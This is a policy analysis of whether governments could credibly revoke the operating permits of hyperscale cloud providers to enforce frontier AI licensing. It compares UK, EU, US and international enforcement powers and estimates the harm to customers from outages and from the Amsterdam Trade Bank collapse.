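# Revoking the operating permits of hyperscale cloud providers, and the too-big-to-sanction problem

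## Cloud providers, frontier AI licences and operating permits

A hyperscale cloud provider rents out computing from very large data centres to many customers. The best known are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Banks, hospitals, government departments and many ordinary businesses run databases, payrolls and patient records on these companies' machines. AI developers also rent large clusters of specialised chips from these providers to train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models.

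Some proposals for licensing frontier AI would require cloud providers to refuse computing to developers without the right licence. A provider that kept failing to refuse could lose its own permission to operate. That threat would frighten a provider, but it is hard to picture a government carrying it out, since the hospitals and banks that use the provider could lose their computing.

### What a provider sells

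Cloud customers rent time on a provider's computers. Worldwide spending on cloud services is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and AI takes a growing share, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Much of the rest goes to ordinary hosting, such as websites, storage and office software, which runs on general-purpose processors. A single hosting customer may need only a few machines.

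To train a frontier model, a developer runs an enormous dataset through it and repeatedly adjusts the model, using tens of thousands of AI accelerators (chips that do simple arithmetic very fast and in parallel). The accelerators have mostly had to sit close together on a very fast network because they constantly exchange partial results. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes an early example, the supercomputer in Iowa that the company built for OpenAI. It had more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, in servers that could each handle 400 gigabits of data a second.

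Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes accelerators, and a popular model needs many of them. But the provider can spread that work over data centres in several countries, and Microsoft notes that inference does not need the same highly specialised infrastructure as building the model. A hospital, for example, might use a finished model to summarise patient notes, but it does not need a training cluster.

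The jobs also look different in the provider's own monitoring data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expect a big training run to use a very large number of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with little internet traffic. They cite research in which software used this kind of data to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. The research data was fairly tidy, though, and they think even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also expect the patterns to change as training methods do. This has probably happened already, because reinforcement learning is now a large part of frontier training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces huge numbers of attempts and learns from the good ones, so a good deal of the "training" is inference.

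### Why the checkpoint sits with the provider

Very few companies own enough computing power for frontier AI. Heim and colleagues name nine notable hyperscalers, including Meta, which mostly uses its computing power itself. A regulator can monitor nine firms, but not everyone who knows how to write AI code.

As for how much is enough, a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for a single training run. Anyone with the billing records can estimate the total:

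operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Heim and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. At an advertised peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 40,000 would be enough. Either number is far more than an individual could assemble. The provider already has most of these numbers because it bills by the chip-hour, and it can calculate the total without opening the customer's files.

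The provider can also cut off access to rented chips at any moment. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, contrast this with controls on chip exports, because a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country.

A developer can evade these controls by hiding behind shell companies or by splitting its work among several providers, much as money launderers break one large deposit into many small ones. The provider may not be neutral either. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues think such pairs have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, since both sides gain when the model advances quickly. A provider with a financial stake in its customer's success is poorly placed to police that customer, so somebody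 has to be able to punish the provider.

### What providers would have to do, and what happens if they don't

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles, including securer, record keeper and verifier. As securers, providers protect the data centre and the models inside it from theft. Heim and colleagues think current defences are probably good enough against opportunists but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. As record keepers, providers keep information about who rented what, which they largely collect already. Verifying customers' claims takes more effort. For example, if a customer declared that it was training several small models, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fitted one big model instead.

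The provider's last role is enforcement. It withholds computing power until the developer shows that it has approval, or slows or stops work that breaks the rules. Providers routinely cut off whole accounts, but blocking one model inside an account is much harder, because today the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise the model.

Egan and Heim detail how the customer check would work, modelling it on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow against money laundering. The government would set a threshold in total computing operations, starting at about the level of GPT-4, and review it regularly. For any customer above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its real owners, check the details against government registries, and ask in broad terms what the computing is for. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50%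 and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached it without passing the checks would lose access, and the provider would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to the government. Egan and Heim expect the burden to be light, because most customers never come near the threshold.

The two papers give much less detail on providers that neglect these duties. Egan and Heim want rewards for whistleblowers, powers to order a provider to stop serving a violator, and "non-trivial penalties" for deliberate non-compliance. Their evidence comes from banking. For more than a decade after 1972, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry.

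A fine of half a million dollars is unlikely to worry a firm with a stake in the next model, because it is only about 1% of the $50 million that Egan and Heim cite as the cost of training GPT-4. A far bigger fine might, and then perhaps nobody would need to threaten anything more drastic.

Heim and colleagues propose spot checks and investigations, and suggest that governments might license cloud providers as they license operators of critical infrastructure in other fields. Compliance could then be a condition of keeping the operating licence or of getting access to cutting-edge AI chips. They do not work out who would revoke the licence, which services the revocation would cover, or what the provider's other customers would do afterwards. The chip option deserves more attention than it gets, because a provider that cannot buy new chips can still serve its existing customers.

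### Which permit this is

An operating permit is an authorization that a provider would need to sell computing, or some class of it. It is easy to confuse with other permits discussed in the same debates.

| Permit | Who holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Building permit | The developer of the site | Putting up a data centre |
| Export licence | The seller of the chips | Sending controlled chips to a buyer abroad |
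| Model licence | The AI developer | Training or releasing a powerful model |
| Operating permit | The cloud provider | Selling computing for as long as the permit lasts |

Only the operating permit gives an authority something to withdraw from a cloud business that is already running. A building permit covers only construction. Refusing the next export licence does not switch off the chips a provider has already installed, and revoking a developer's model licence affects only one of the provider's many customers.

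An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three stages at which a government could require a licence for frontier AI: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. An operating permit belongs to the first stage, but it binds the cloud provider as well as the developer renting its hardware. In 2023 Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, called for licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the data centres behind them. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. Their licence would be close to an operating permit, but Microsoft's list of conditions covers how an operator would get it and what it would then have to do, not how it might lose it.

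In practice, governments can blur these distinctions. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's model Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the company could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone, including Americans, and calls this a licensing regime in all but name. However, the order applied to one developer's model and not to the cloud business.

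The United States does not currently require cloud providers to hold an operating permit. Tan reports that, as of May 2026, American law allowed companies to rent out advanced chips remotely, even to Chinese customers and from data centres on American soil. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives but was not yet law, would let the government treat such rentals as exports and require licences for them. Those licences would cover dealings with particular customers, so a provider would not need one simply to be in business.

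No jurisdiction seems to require a permit specifically for frontier-scale cloud services, meaning computing above a stated threshold that is large enough to train or run the most capable models. China probably comes closest, because it treats cloud hosting as a telecommunications service and requires a business licence for it, but that licence is not aimed at frontier AI.

### From a warning to full revocation

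Suppose a country did create one, and a provider broke its terms. The authority would have roughly five penalties to choose from, in rising order:

1. A warning, with a date by which the provider must fix the problem.
2. A fine.
3. A supervised agreement. The provider promises specific changes, and an outside monitor checks on them and reports to the authority.
4. Partial revocation. The provider loses its permit for a defined part of the business, such as frontier-scale services, and carries on with the rest.
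5. Full revocation, which ends the provider's right to sell any of its services.

The first three penalties fall mainly on the provider. It pays money or lets an outsider inspect its files, and a hospital that rents its servers will hardly notice. Partial revocation affects some customers, though they are mostly AI developers if the authority chooses its scope well. Full revocation affects everybody. Third-party harm is the loss that a penalty causes to customers and the public, who did nothing wrong. With the most severe penalties, it could easily exceed the harm to the offender.

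The heaviest penalty also affects the lighter ones. A provider agrees to a monitor partly because it fears the consequences of refusing. If the provider is sure those consequences would be minor, the authority has to bargain for every promise.

### "Too big to sanction"

Bank regulators have faced this difficulty before. The phrase "too big to fail" became common after 1984, when US regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and Congressman Stewart McKinney used it at a hearing to describe what he called a new kind of bank. It means that some banks owe so much to so many others that a government will save them whatever mistakes they made.

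The phrase "too big to jail" extended the same worry from bankruptcy to criminal prosecution. It spread after the 2008 financial crisis, and especially after the British bank HSBC avoided a criminal conviction for money laundering in 2012. A few months later the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some institutions were difficult to prosecute because of their size, since charges could damage the economy. He later backed away from this unusually frank remark.

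The phrase "too big to sanction" has no specific origin, and people use it loosely, sometimes about countries and economic sanctions. Applied to a cloud provider, it means that an authority has the legal power to impose the heaviest penalty and has proved the violation, but holds back because the penalty would harm customers, such as hospitals, that rely on the provider's computers.

A provider will care about the carry-through probability, the chance that an authority imposes the penalty once it has proved a violation. If that chance is close to zero, making the penalty harsher on paper achieves very little, and may make things worse by giving the authority another reason to hesitate. Is loss of the permit a believable threat against a firm of this size? If not, could a narrower revocation, or better preparation for the customers, make it one?

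## Which authorities could withdraw a permit, and under what law

No authority in Britain, the European Union or the United States could withdraw a permit for frontier-scale computing, because no such permit is in force. The nearest existing powers come from financial regulation and export control. Lawmakers designed them for other problems, such as cloud outages that stop banks from working, or Chinese firms renting American chips. But they were dealing with the same companies and had to decide how much damage to customers they would accept.

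### Britain can shut a provider out of finance

Britain's power comes closest to revocation. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must first consult the regulators and give the supplier reasonable time to object.

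The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft's Irish operating company and Oracle's British one. All four are subsidiaries of American companies, and three are incorporated in Luxembourg or Ireland. A regulator's order would go to the subsidiary, and the parent's data centres in Virginia or Iowa would keep operating.

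The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share oversight of the four companies but did not license them. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designation is not the same as authorisation, and the oversight covers only the resilience of services for UK financial firms.

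If one of these companies breaks the rules, a regulator can publish a statement saying so. Under section 312R of the Act, it can also bar the company from taking on financial firms as customers or continuing to serve them, bar the firms from using it, or attach conditions to the service. The chapter on critical third parties gives the regulator no power to fine the company, though the UK government has planned fines for designated suppliers in a separate cyber-security bill. Any sanction stronger than a public statement therefore has to affect the service itself.

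A regulator may use section 312R only if satisfied that doing so will not threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. Yet the Treasury designated these four companies because a disruption to their services could pose that threat. Together, the two tests come close to ruling out a sudden and complete ban on Amazon, at least until the banks can move to other providers.

A notice can still be limited to one service or one group of customers. The Bank of England's statement of policy on enforcement against critical third parties sets out its plans to consider whether other suppliers are available and whether customers need a transition period. It gives the example of a restriction on one service, which the regulator would lift once the provider had fixed the problem. A ban on new contracts would probably pass the stability test too, since no bank would lose a service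 it already used.

A case would take time. Investigators would gather documents and compel people to answer questions. The Bank would ordinarily give 28 days' notice of any settlement talks and then allow about 28 days for them. If the talks failed, the regulator would send a warning notice, hear the replies and then issue a decision notice. Any banks covered by the ban would also receive both notices.

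Section 312N also gives the regulators a faster power. They can direct a critical third party to do or stop doing something whenever this seems necessary or expedient for their objectives. They need not prove a violation, and the direction can take effect immediately if they reasonably consider that necessary. A company that follows a direction meant to protect financial stability is immune from claims for damages, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. The drafters of a frontier AI law might want to copy this immunity, because a provider that cuts off a large customer on government orders could otherwise face an expensive contract dispute.

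None of these powers has much to do with frontier AI yet. A provider would not break a rule about keeping British banks online merely by renting a cluster to an unlicensed developer. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as well, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, but the committee's concern is again what would happen to finance if such a firm failed.

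### The EU reaches the provider through its customers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, deals with the same dependence. On 18 November 2025, the three EU agencies that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets named 19 critical technology providers. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl among them. Each provider has one of the agencies as its "Lead Overseer".

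The Lead Overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider that refuses documents, inspections or follow-up reports has at least 30 days to comply. After that, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with sales of $100 billion a year, the maximum penalty would be about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in total, which is 0.5% of its annual sales.

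A provider that ignores a recommendation does not risk this penalty. Providers have 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why they won't. If a provider does neither, or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer publishes its name and the nature of the problem. National supervisors then tell the banks about the risk and expect them to manage it.

If a bank does not manage the risk, its supervisor can warn it that an order may follow. As a last resort, the supervisor can make the bank suspend all or part of its use of the provider's service until the provider has dealt with the risk. It can even make the bank end the contract. The same can happen if a provider blocks an inspection. For the largest banks in the eurozone, the supervisor is the European Central Bank.

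Unlike withdrawing a permit, the order binds the bank rather than the provider. Each supervisor would have to issue orders to its banks under its own authority, so a provider could lose its German bank customers but keep its Spanish ones. The EU rules provide for coordination, but the Lead Overseer's opinions to supervisors on such cases are neither binding nor public.

Before ordering a suspension, the supervisor must weigh the risk to the bank's operations and give the bank enough time to adjust its contracts. The Lead Overseer must also try to minimise disruption to customers outside finance, such as a hospital on the same cloud. Before it makes a recommendation, it gives the provider 30 days to show how these customers might suffer, so the company under investigation would be the one presenting their interests.

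The EU AI Act grants stronger powers, but over different companies. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious EU-wide risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same hypothetical company with $100 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, six times the DORA maximum. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start using these powers in August 2026.

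Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, so the Commission can use these articles against them as developers, but not merely for renting computers to someone else. If another developer trained a dangerous model on Microsoft's cloud, the Commission could order that developer to withdraw the model from the European market, but Microsoft would keep its right to rent out the cluster.

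### American export control comes with a licence

American export law does require a licence to export some advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need one and who may receive them. It can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026). No British or European regulator has such broad discretion over a cloud provider.

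The licence covers the movement of goods, however. BIS may be able to refuse or attach conditions to an American provider's shipment of chips to a new data centre in Malaysia, but nothing is exported when the provider buys chips for a data centre in Virginia. Tan explains that BIS therefore has few tools for controlling remote access to computers on American soil. BIS could always have used licence conditions to control access to foreign data centres that use American chips, but as of May 2026 it had chosen not to.

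The agency changed course on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which an agency issues before it has finished taking comments. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), describes a licence requirement for exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Further controls apply where an exporter knows that the chips are going to a business that provides such remote access above a stated limit.

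The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 40,000 to 60,000 H100s, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than frontier-scale ones. It would easily have covered INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that rented around 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, as Tan reports.

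The Remote Access Security Act would extend export licensing to data centres inside the United States. Tan adds that BIS could then impose civil and criminal penalties on companies that did not comply, whether they operated abroad or in the United States.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three named in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

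If it became law, the United States might gain a power similar to partial revocation. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can already punish violators by revoking their licences and forbidding them to export. If remote access counted as a kind of export, the department could perhaps forbid a provider to rent advanced chips to any foreigner. American hospitals could continue to use the provider's services, but so could American AI developers, and most of the leading developers are American. The scheme would not cover a provider that had let an unlicensed developer in San Francisco train a frontier model.

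Cutting off the chip supply is probably the better option, since it leaves existing customers alone and companies can do it without a statute. ABP Live repeats a CNBC report that Nvidia has said it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their graphics chips to Chinese companies. But such a refusal depends on the goodwill of a seller that would normally prefer to sell, and Nvidia was under heavy pressure from Washington at the time.

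### Appeals, and whether the penalty waits for them

A provider that could lose a large business would challenge the withdrawal in court. Its customers, and anyone worried about a dangerous training run, would mainly want to know whether the withdrawal takes effect before the case ends.

| Measure | Who can challenge it, and where | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| UK ban or conditions (section 312R) | The provider or an affected financial firm, in the Upper Tribunal | Normally yes, until the case ends |
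| UK direction (section 312N) | The provider, in the Upper Tribunal | No, if the regulator reasonably finds that it must start at once |
| DORA demand for information or an inspection | The provider, before a board of appeal and then the EU Court of Justice | No, unless the board or the court suspends it |
| DORA order to stop using a provider | The bank, under national law | It depends on the country, but the bank must get time to adjust |
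| EU AI Act fine | The model developer, in the EU Court of Justice | No, unless the court suspends it |
| Revocation of a US export licence | The licence holder, before a senior Commerce Department official | No, unless the official grants a stay |

American law gives the government the most freedom to withdraw a permit. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court. A company that loses its appeal inside the Commerce Department therefore has few arguments left, though it can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal authority.

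Customers can sometimes go to court themselves. In September 2020 the Commerce Department was about to ban WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, under a different law on economic emergencies. A group of American users sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge in California blocked the ban just before it was due to start. The UK Act lets affected banks refer a ban to the Tribunal. If a cloud provider were threatened with full revocation, thousands of its customers would have good reason to sue, and their case would be more sympathetic than the provider's.

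A stay protects these customers, but it works poorly for AI training because the developer can keep training while the case continues. A run of the size that Heim and colleagues describe takes about 90 days, and a contested revocation could easily last for years. By the time a tribunal upheld the penalty, the developer would have finished the model and several successors. A sensible permit law would therefore let the authority order the provider to stop a single suspicious workload immediately, subject to a quick review, and leave the permit itself to the courts' normal timetable. Section 312N is a reasonable template for such orders.

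### An international agency could only suspend a country

Frontier AI is an international business, so some people would rather have an international agency oversee it. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes "jurisdictional certification", in which such an agency would certify countries rather than companies.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. The agency would check whether each country had put the standards into its own law and was enforcing them, and would certify those that passed. Member states would then refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and would not export specialised chips or other AI inputs to those countries.

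This arrangement is attractive because governments keep control of their own companies. Few would give foreign inspectors free access to a leading AI laboratory, but they might let an agency examine their licensing office. For the same reason, the agency could not withdraw Amazon's permit. At most, it could find that the United States was not supervising Amazon properly and suspend the American certificate until the US government acted.

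Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from civil aviation. Each country licenses its own airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well the country's regulator supervises them. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but it can publish a serious safety concern about a country, and other governments then decide how to respond.

Aviation authorities do not always reach the same decision about the same country. In 2015 ICAO raised a serious concern about Thailand's aviation regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. The EU reviewed the regulator that month and banned no Thai airlines. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

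The American ratings have only two levels. The Federal Aviation Administration puts a country in Category 2 if it finds that the country's regulator falls short of ICAO's standards. Airlines from that country can usually keep their existing American routes, but they cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on their flights under American flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. The rating did not force any cancellations, but Mexican airlines could not add American routes while their American rivals expanded. The rating essentially caps growth for a whole country's airlines, which may be a large part of why the United States was willing to impose it on such a close neighbour.

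The EU can be harsher, because it can use its air safety list to ban either a single airline or every airline licensed by a country. In 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines. It let Garuda, the national carrier, and a few others back in 2009, and removed the last Indonesian airlines from the list in 2018. A blanket ban can therefore be lifted for individual companies as they prove they are safe, which matters to a careful company whose national regulator is lax.

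Aviation is an encouraging precedent in some ways, but it makes the idea look a little more workable than it is. Travellers can often take another airline, and the countries with poor ratings have rarely been the ones that build the aircraft. The United States is home to the largest cloud providers and designs most of the chips they use. If an agency suspended the American certificate, the other members would have to restrict trade with their own main supplier. They would also be punishing every American AI firm for the failings of one provider and its regulator. The agency would know that suspending a country could harm third parties even more than fully revoking a provider's permit.

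Certification could still influence smaller countries that hope to attract data centres, because a government that wanted a steady supply of chips would have a strong reason to pass and enforce a permit law. It would be harder to influence a large country that hosts the offending provider and is inclined to protect it.

### When the provider is foreign

Most governments that might want to punish a hyperscale cloud provider are outside its home country, where it has its headquarters. They can order the local subsidiary to stop selling, fine it and seize its local assets, or forbid their own banks and public bodies to use it, but they cannot switch off a training cluster on another continent. If France barred a provider that was training an unlicensed model in Virginia, the provider would lose its French revenue and its French customers would lose their cloud service, but the training would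 continue.

Investigating a provider can be difficult when its premises are outside the EU. Under DORA, the Lead Overseer may inspect them only if the provider consents and the other country's authority has been officially notified and does not object. DORA also requires critical providers from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. According to the recital in Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), this is because penalties against a company established abroad might be hard to enforce.

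A government can also try to reduce its dependence on the foreign provider. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance and make public bodies use the higher levels for sensitive work. In some cases they would have to replace a foreign service with a European one. Chavez doubts that changing the owner would do much to reduce the risk of an American cut-off, because a European cloud may still depend on American chips, software and updates. He may be right, but a European regulator would still have less reason to hesitate over penalizing a foreign provider if hospitals had already moved to another one.

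The home government can make a foreign penalty far more effective, if it wants to. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut off MBaer, a Swiss bank, from the American financial system, and so from dollars, while the bank was appealing against the Swiss regulator's order revoking its licence. MBaer dropped the appeal and went into liquidation the next day, as Chavez recounts, although the Treasury never finalised its proposal. MBaer was not too big to sanction, but two governments acting together might also be able to do to a cloud provider what neither could do alone.

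By contrast, Washington has lately tried to protect American technology firms from foreign penalties and regulation. In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he thought unfair to American companies. When the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million that April under its competition rules for large digital platforms, the White House called the fines economic extortion. In August Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and limits on American chip exports on countries with digital taxes or regulations.

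The Commission kept issuing fines. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, reportedly after waiting several days because of worries about a trade deal. Trump then threatened a trade investigation. In December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. The US trade office then named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, as possible targets for fees or restrictions, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States.

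Canada gave way under similar pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and within days the government dropped it, just before the first payments were due.

The European fines show that American threats do not always work. But the fine on Google was roughly 1% of its parent company's annual revenue, and Google could pay it without shutting down any services. Barring Amazon or Microsoft from Europe would cost the company far more and give Washington a much stronger reason to retaliate, which it could do by restricting the chips and software Europe would need to replace the banned provider.

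## The harm to customers and the credibility of the threat

No government seems ever to have shut down a hyperscale cloud provider, so nobody knows how much harm a full revocation would do. The best evidence comes from smaller events, mainly outages of a few hours and the failure of a Dutch bank whose suppliers cut it off. These suggest the harm to third parties would be very large. A provider can work this out as easily as the authority can, so it will take the threat less seriously.

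### How much runs on three companies

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the worldwide market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16%, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). No other company had a share close to Google's. Oracle and Alibaba had about 4% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

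Market shares depend on what researchers count. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) puts AWS's share at 32% for the last quarter of 2025, so 30% is a fair round number for the largest provider.

Synergy's figure for AWS's market share fell by three percentage points in a year, but customers did not come to depend on AWS any less. AWS's revenue grew by 39% over the same year, and it lost share only because the whole market grew by 55%, with AI services now making up about a third of it. A hospital that kept its records with AWS last year probably still does.

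Dependence can be heavier in a single country than the worldwide shares suggest. The UK Treasury found that more than 65% of British organisations rely on the same four providers, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’*. That figure is hard to interpret, though, because an organisation might rent servers for its website and run its payroll elsewhere, and some use two or three of the four providers. EU supervisors should have a better view of the financial sector, because DORA makes every bank keep a register of its technology contracts.

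Governments are also large customers. In December 2022 the US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. If an American authority fully revoked one of these companies' permits, it would cut off a supplier to the US military.

### Two outages in October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault began in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that many of AWS's other services use.

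Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. Two automatic programs were updating its DNS entry at the same time. One was running late and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left the entry empty, so nothing could make a new connection to the database.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for fixing it. Customers had trouble starting new servers until early the next afternoon. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, and some data warehouses took until the following morning to recover.

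The effects spread far beyond Virginia. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website had problems. People who phoned call centres that ran on AWS heard busy tones or silence. For nearly three hours, AWS customers could not open a support request.

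Microsoft also had an outage on 29 October. It lasted a little over eight hours, from 15:45 UTC to 00:05 UTC the next day, according to Help Desk Geek. A faulty configuration change had disabled part of Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to Microsoft's services and those of its customers. SiliconANGLE's *Azure outage takes multiple Microsoft services, customer websites offline* (2025) names Starbucks, Costco and the bank Capital One among the customers affected. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (2025) reports that an airline and an airport also had trouble.

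The AWS outage was larger than the Azure outage. Parametrix, which insures against outages, monitors more than 7,000 online services. It reports in *Azure AFD Outage* that about 12% of them showed some disruption on 29 October, roughly a third of the number during the AWS outage. That would put the AWS figure at around 36%, although it includes minor glitches as well as complete failures.

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the money lost in the AWS outage. CRN gives a potential loss of $581 million, which is the top of a range from CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risks for insurers. The bottom of the range is $38 million. Both figures cover only insured losses, so the full cost was presumably higher.

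Outages like these are fairly routine. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes two at the end of September 2026, each lasting just under six hours. After one, Microsoft told customers that they could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the impact. Most organisations have learned to cope with occasional outages of a few hours, but few have had any reason to prepare for losing a provider permanently.

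### Why a revocation would be worse

During the AWS outage, ordinary rented servers that were already running stayed up. Customers mostly had trouble starting new ones or using services that depended on DynamoDB. A hospital with its patient records on a running server might have noticed very little, but full revocation would eventually stop that server too.

The fault also began in one region, so customers who kept a second copy of their DynamoDB data in another region could still use it. But a backup with the same provider would be useless if the authority withdrew the permit for every region under its control.

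The biggest difference between an outage and a revocation is probably that everyone expects an outage to end. A shop that can't take orders in the morning may get many of them that evening, and a bank can process delayed payments overnight. After a week without service, the shop's customers have gone elsewhere and some employers can't pay wages. The daily cost of a revocation would therefore tend to rise at first, and fall only as the provider's customers found replacements.

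A loss of $581 million over 14.5 hours is about $40 million an hour. If losses continued at that rate, 30 days would cost about $29 billion. This rough estimate uses the top of CyberCube's range, but it leaves out uninsured losses and all of AWS's other regions.

An outage is worse in one way, though, because it comes without warning, while an authority can give notice of a revocation. With enough notice, a well-organised bank could move its systems and lose very little. The time needed varies enormously between customers, and they can only move their systems if they have somewhere to move them.

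### A bank that lost its suppliers

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a small Dutch lender with about 23,000 private account holders. Alfa Bank, a large private bank in Russia, owned about 78% of it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Britain put Alfa Bank on its sanctions list on 24 March, and the United States listed both banks on 6 April. Each country gave companies 30 days to end their dealings with the bank, according to *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a statement of facts from DNB, the Dutch central bank.

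Microsoft took the bank's computer systems offline eight days before the bankruptcy, as the law firm VBK explains in *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* (2022). Staff lost their email. The bank's trustees later argued that Microsoft could have waited until early May, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable.

Computable reports that Amazon cut the bank off too. But according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, the fullest account in English, Amazon had only given notice that it would stop storing the bank's files, and it cooperated quickly with the trustees.

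A plan to sell the bank collapsed on the evening of 21 April, and a court declared the bank bankrupt the next day. It was still solvent and had assets of about €954 million. The Dutch finance minister told parliament that the bank failed mainly because it had lost operational control, including control of its IT systems (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

DNB adds that the bank had wanted to close in an orderly way. It could not, because it needed its British and American suppliers in order to pay everyone back, and it could not find replacements at short notice. A cloud customer might have the same problem after a revocation, since it would need its old provider's computers to move its data to a new provider.

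The bank had other troubles, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of losing cloud services. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, several large Dutch banks refused to make its payments, and a supplier cut its connection to the European payment system. It also struggled to find new suppliers because sanctions had made it risky to serve. A hospital that lost AWS would not have that problem, and Microsoft or Google would want its business if they had the capacity.

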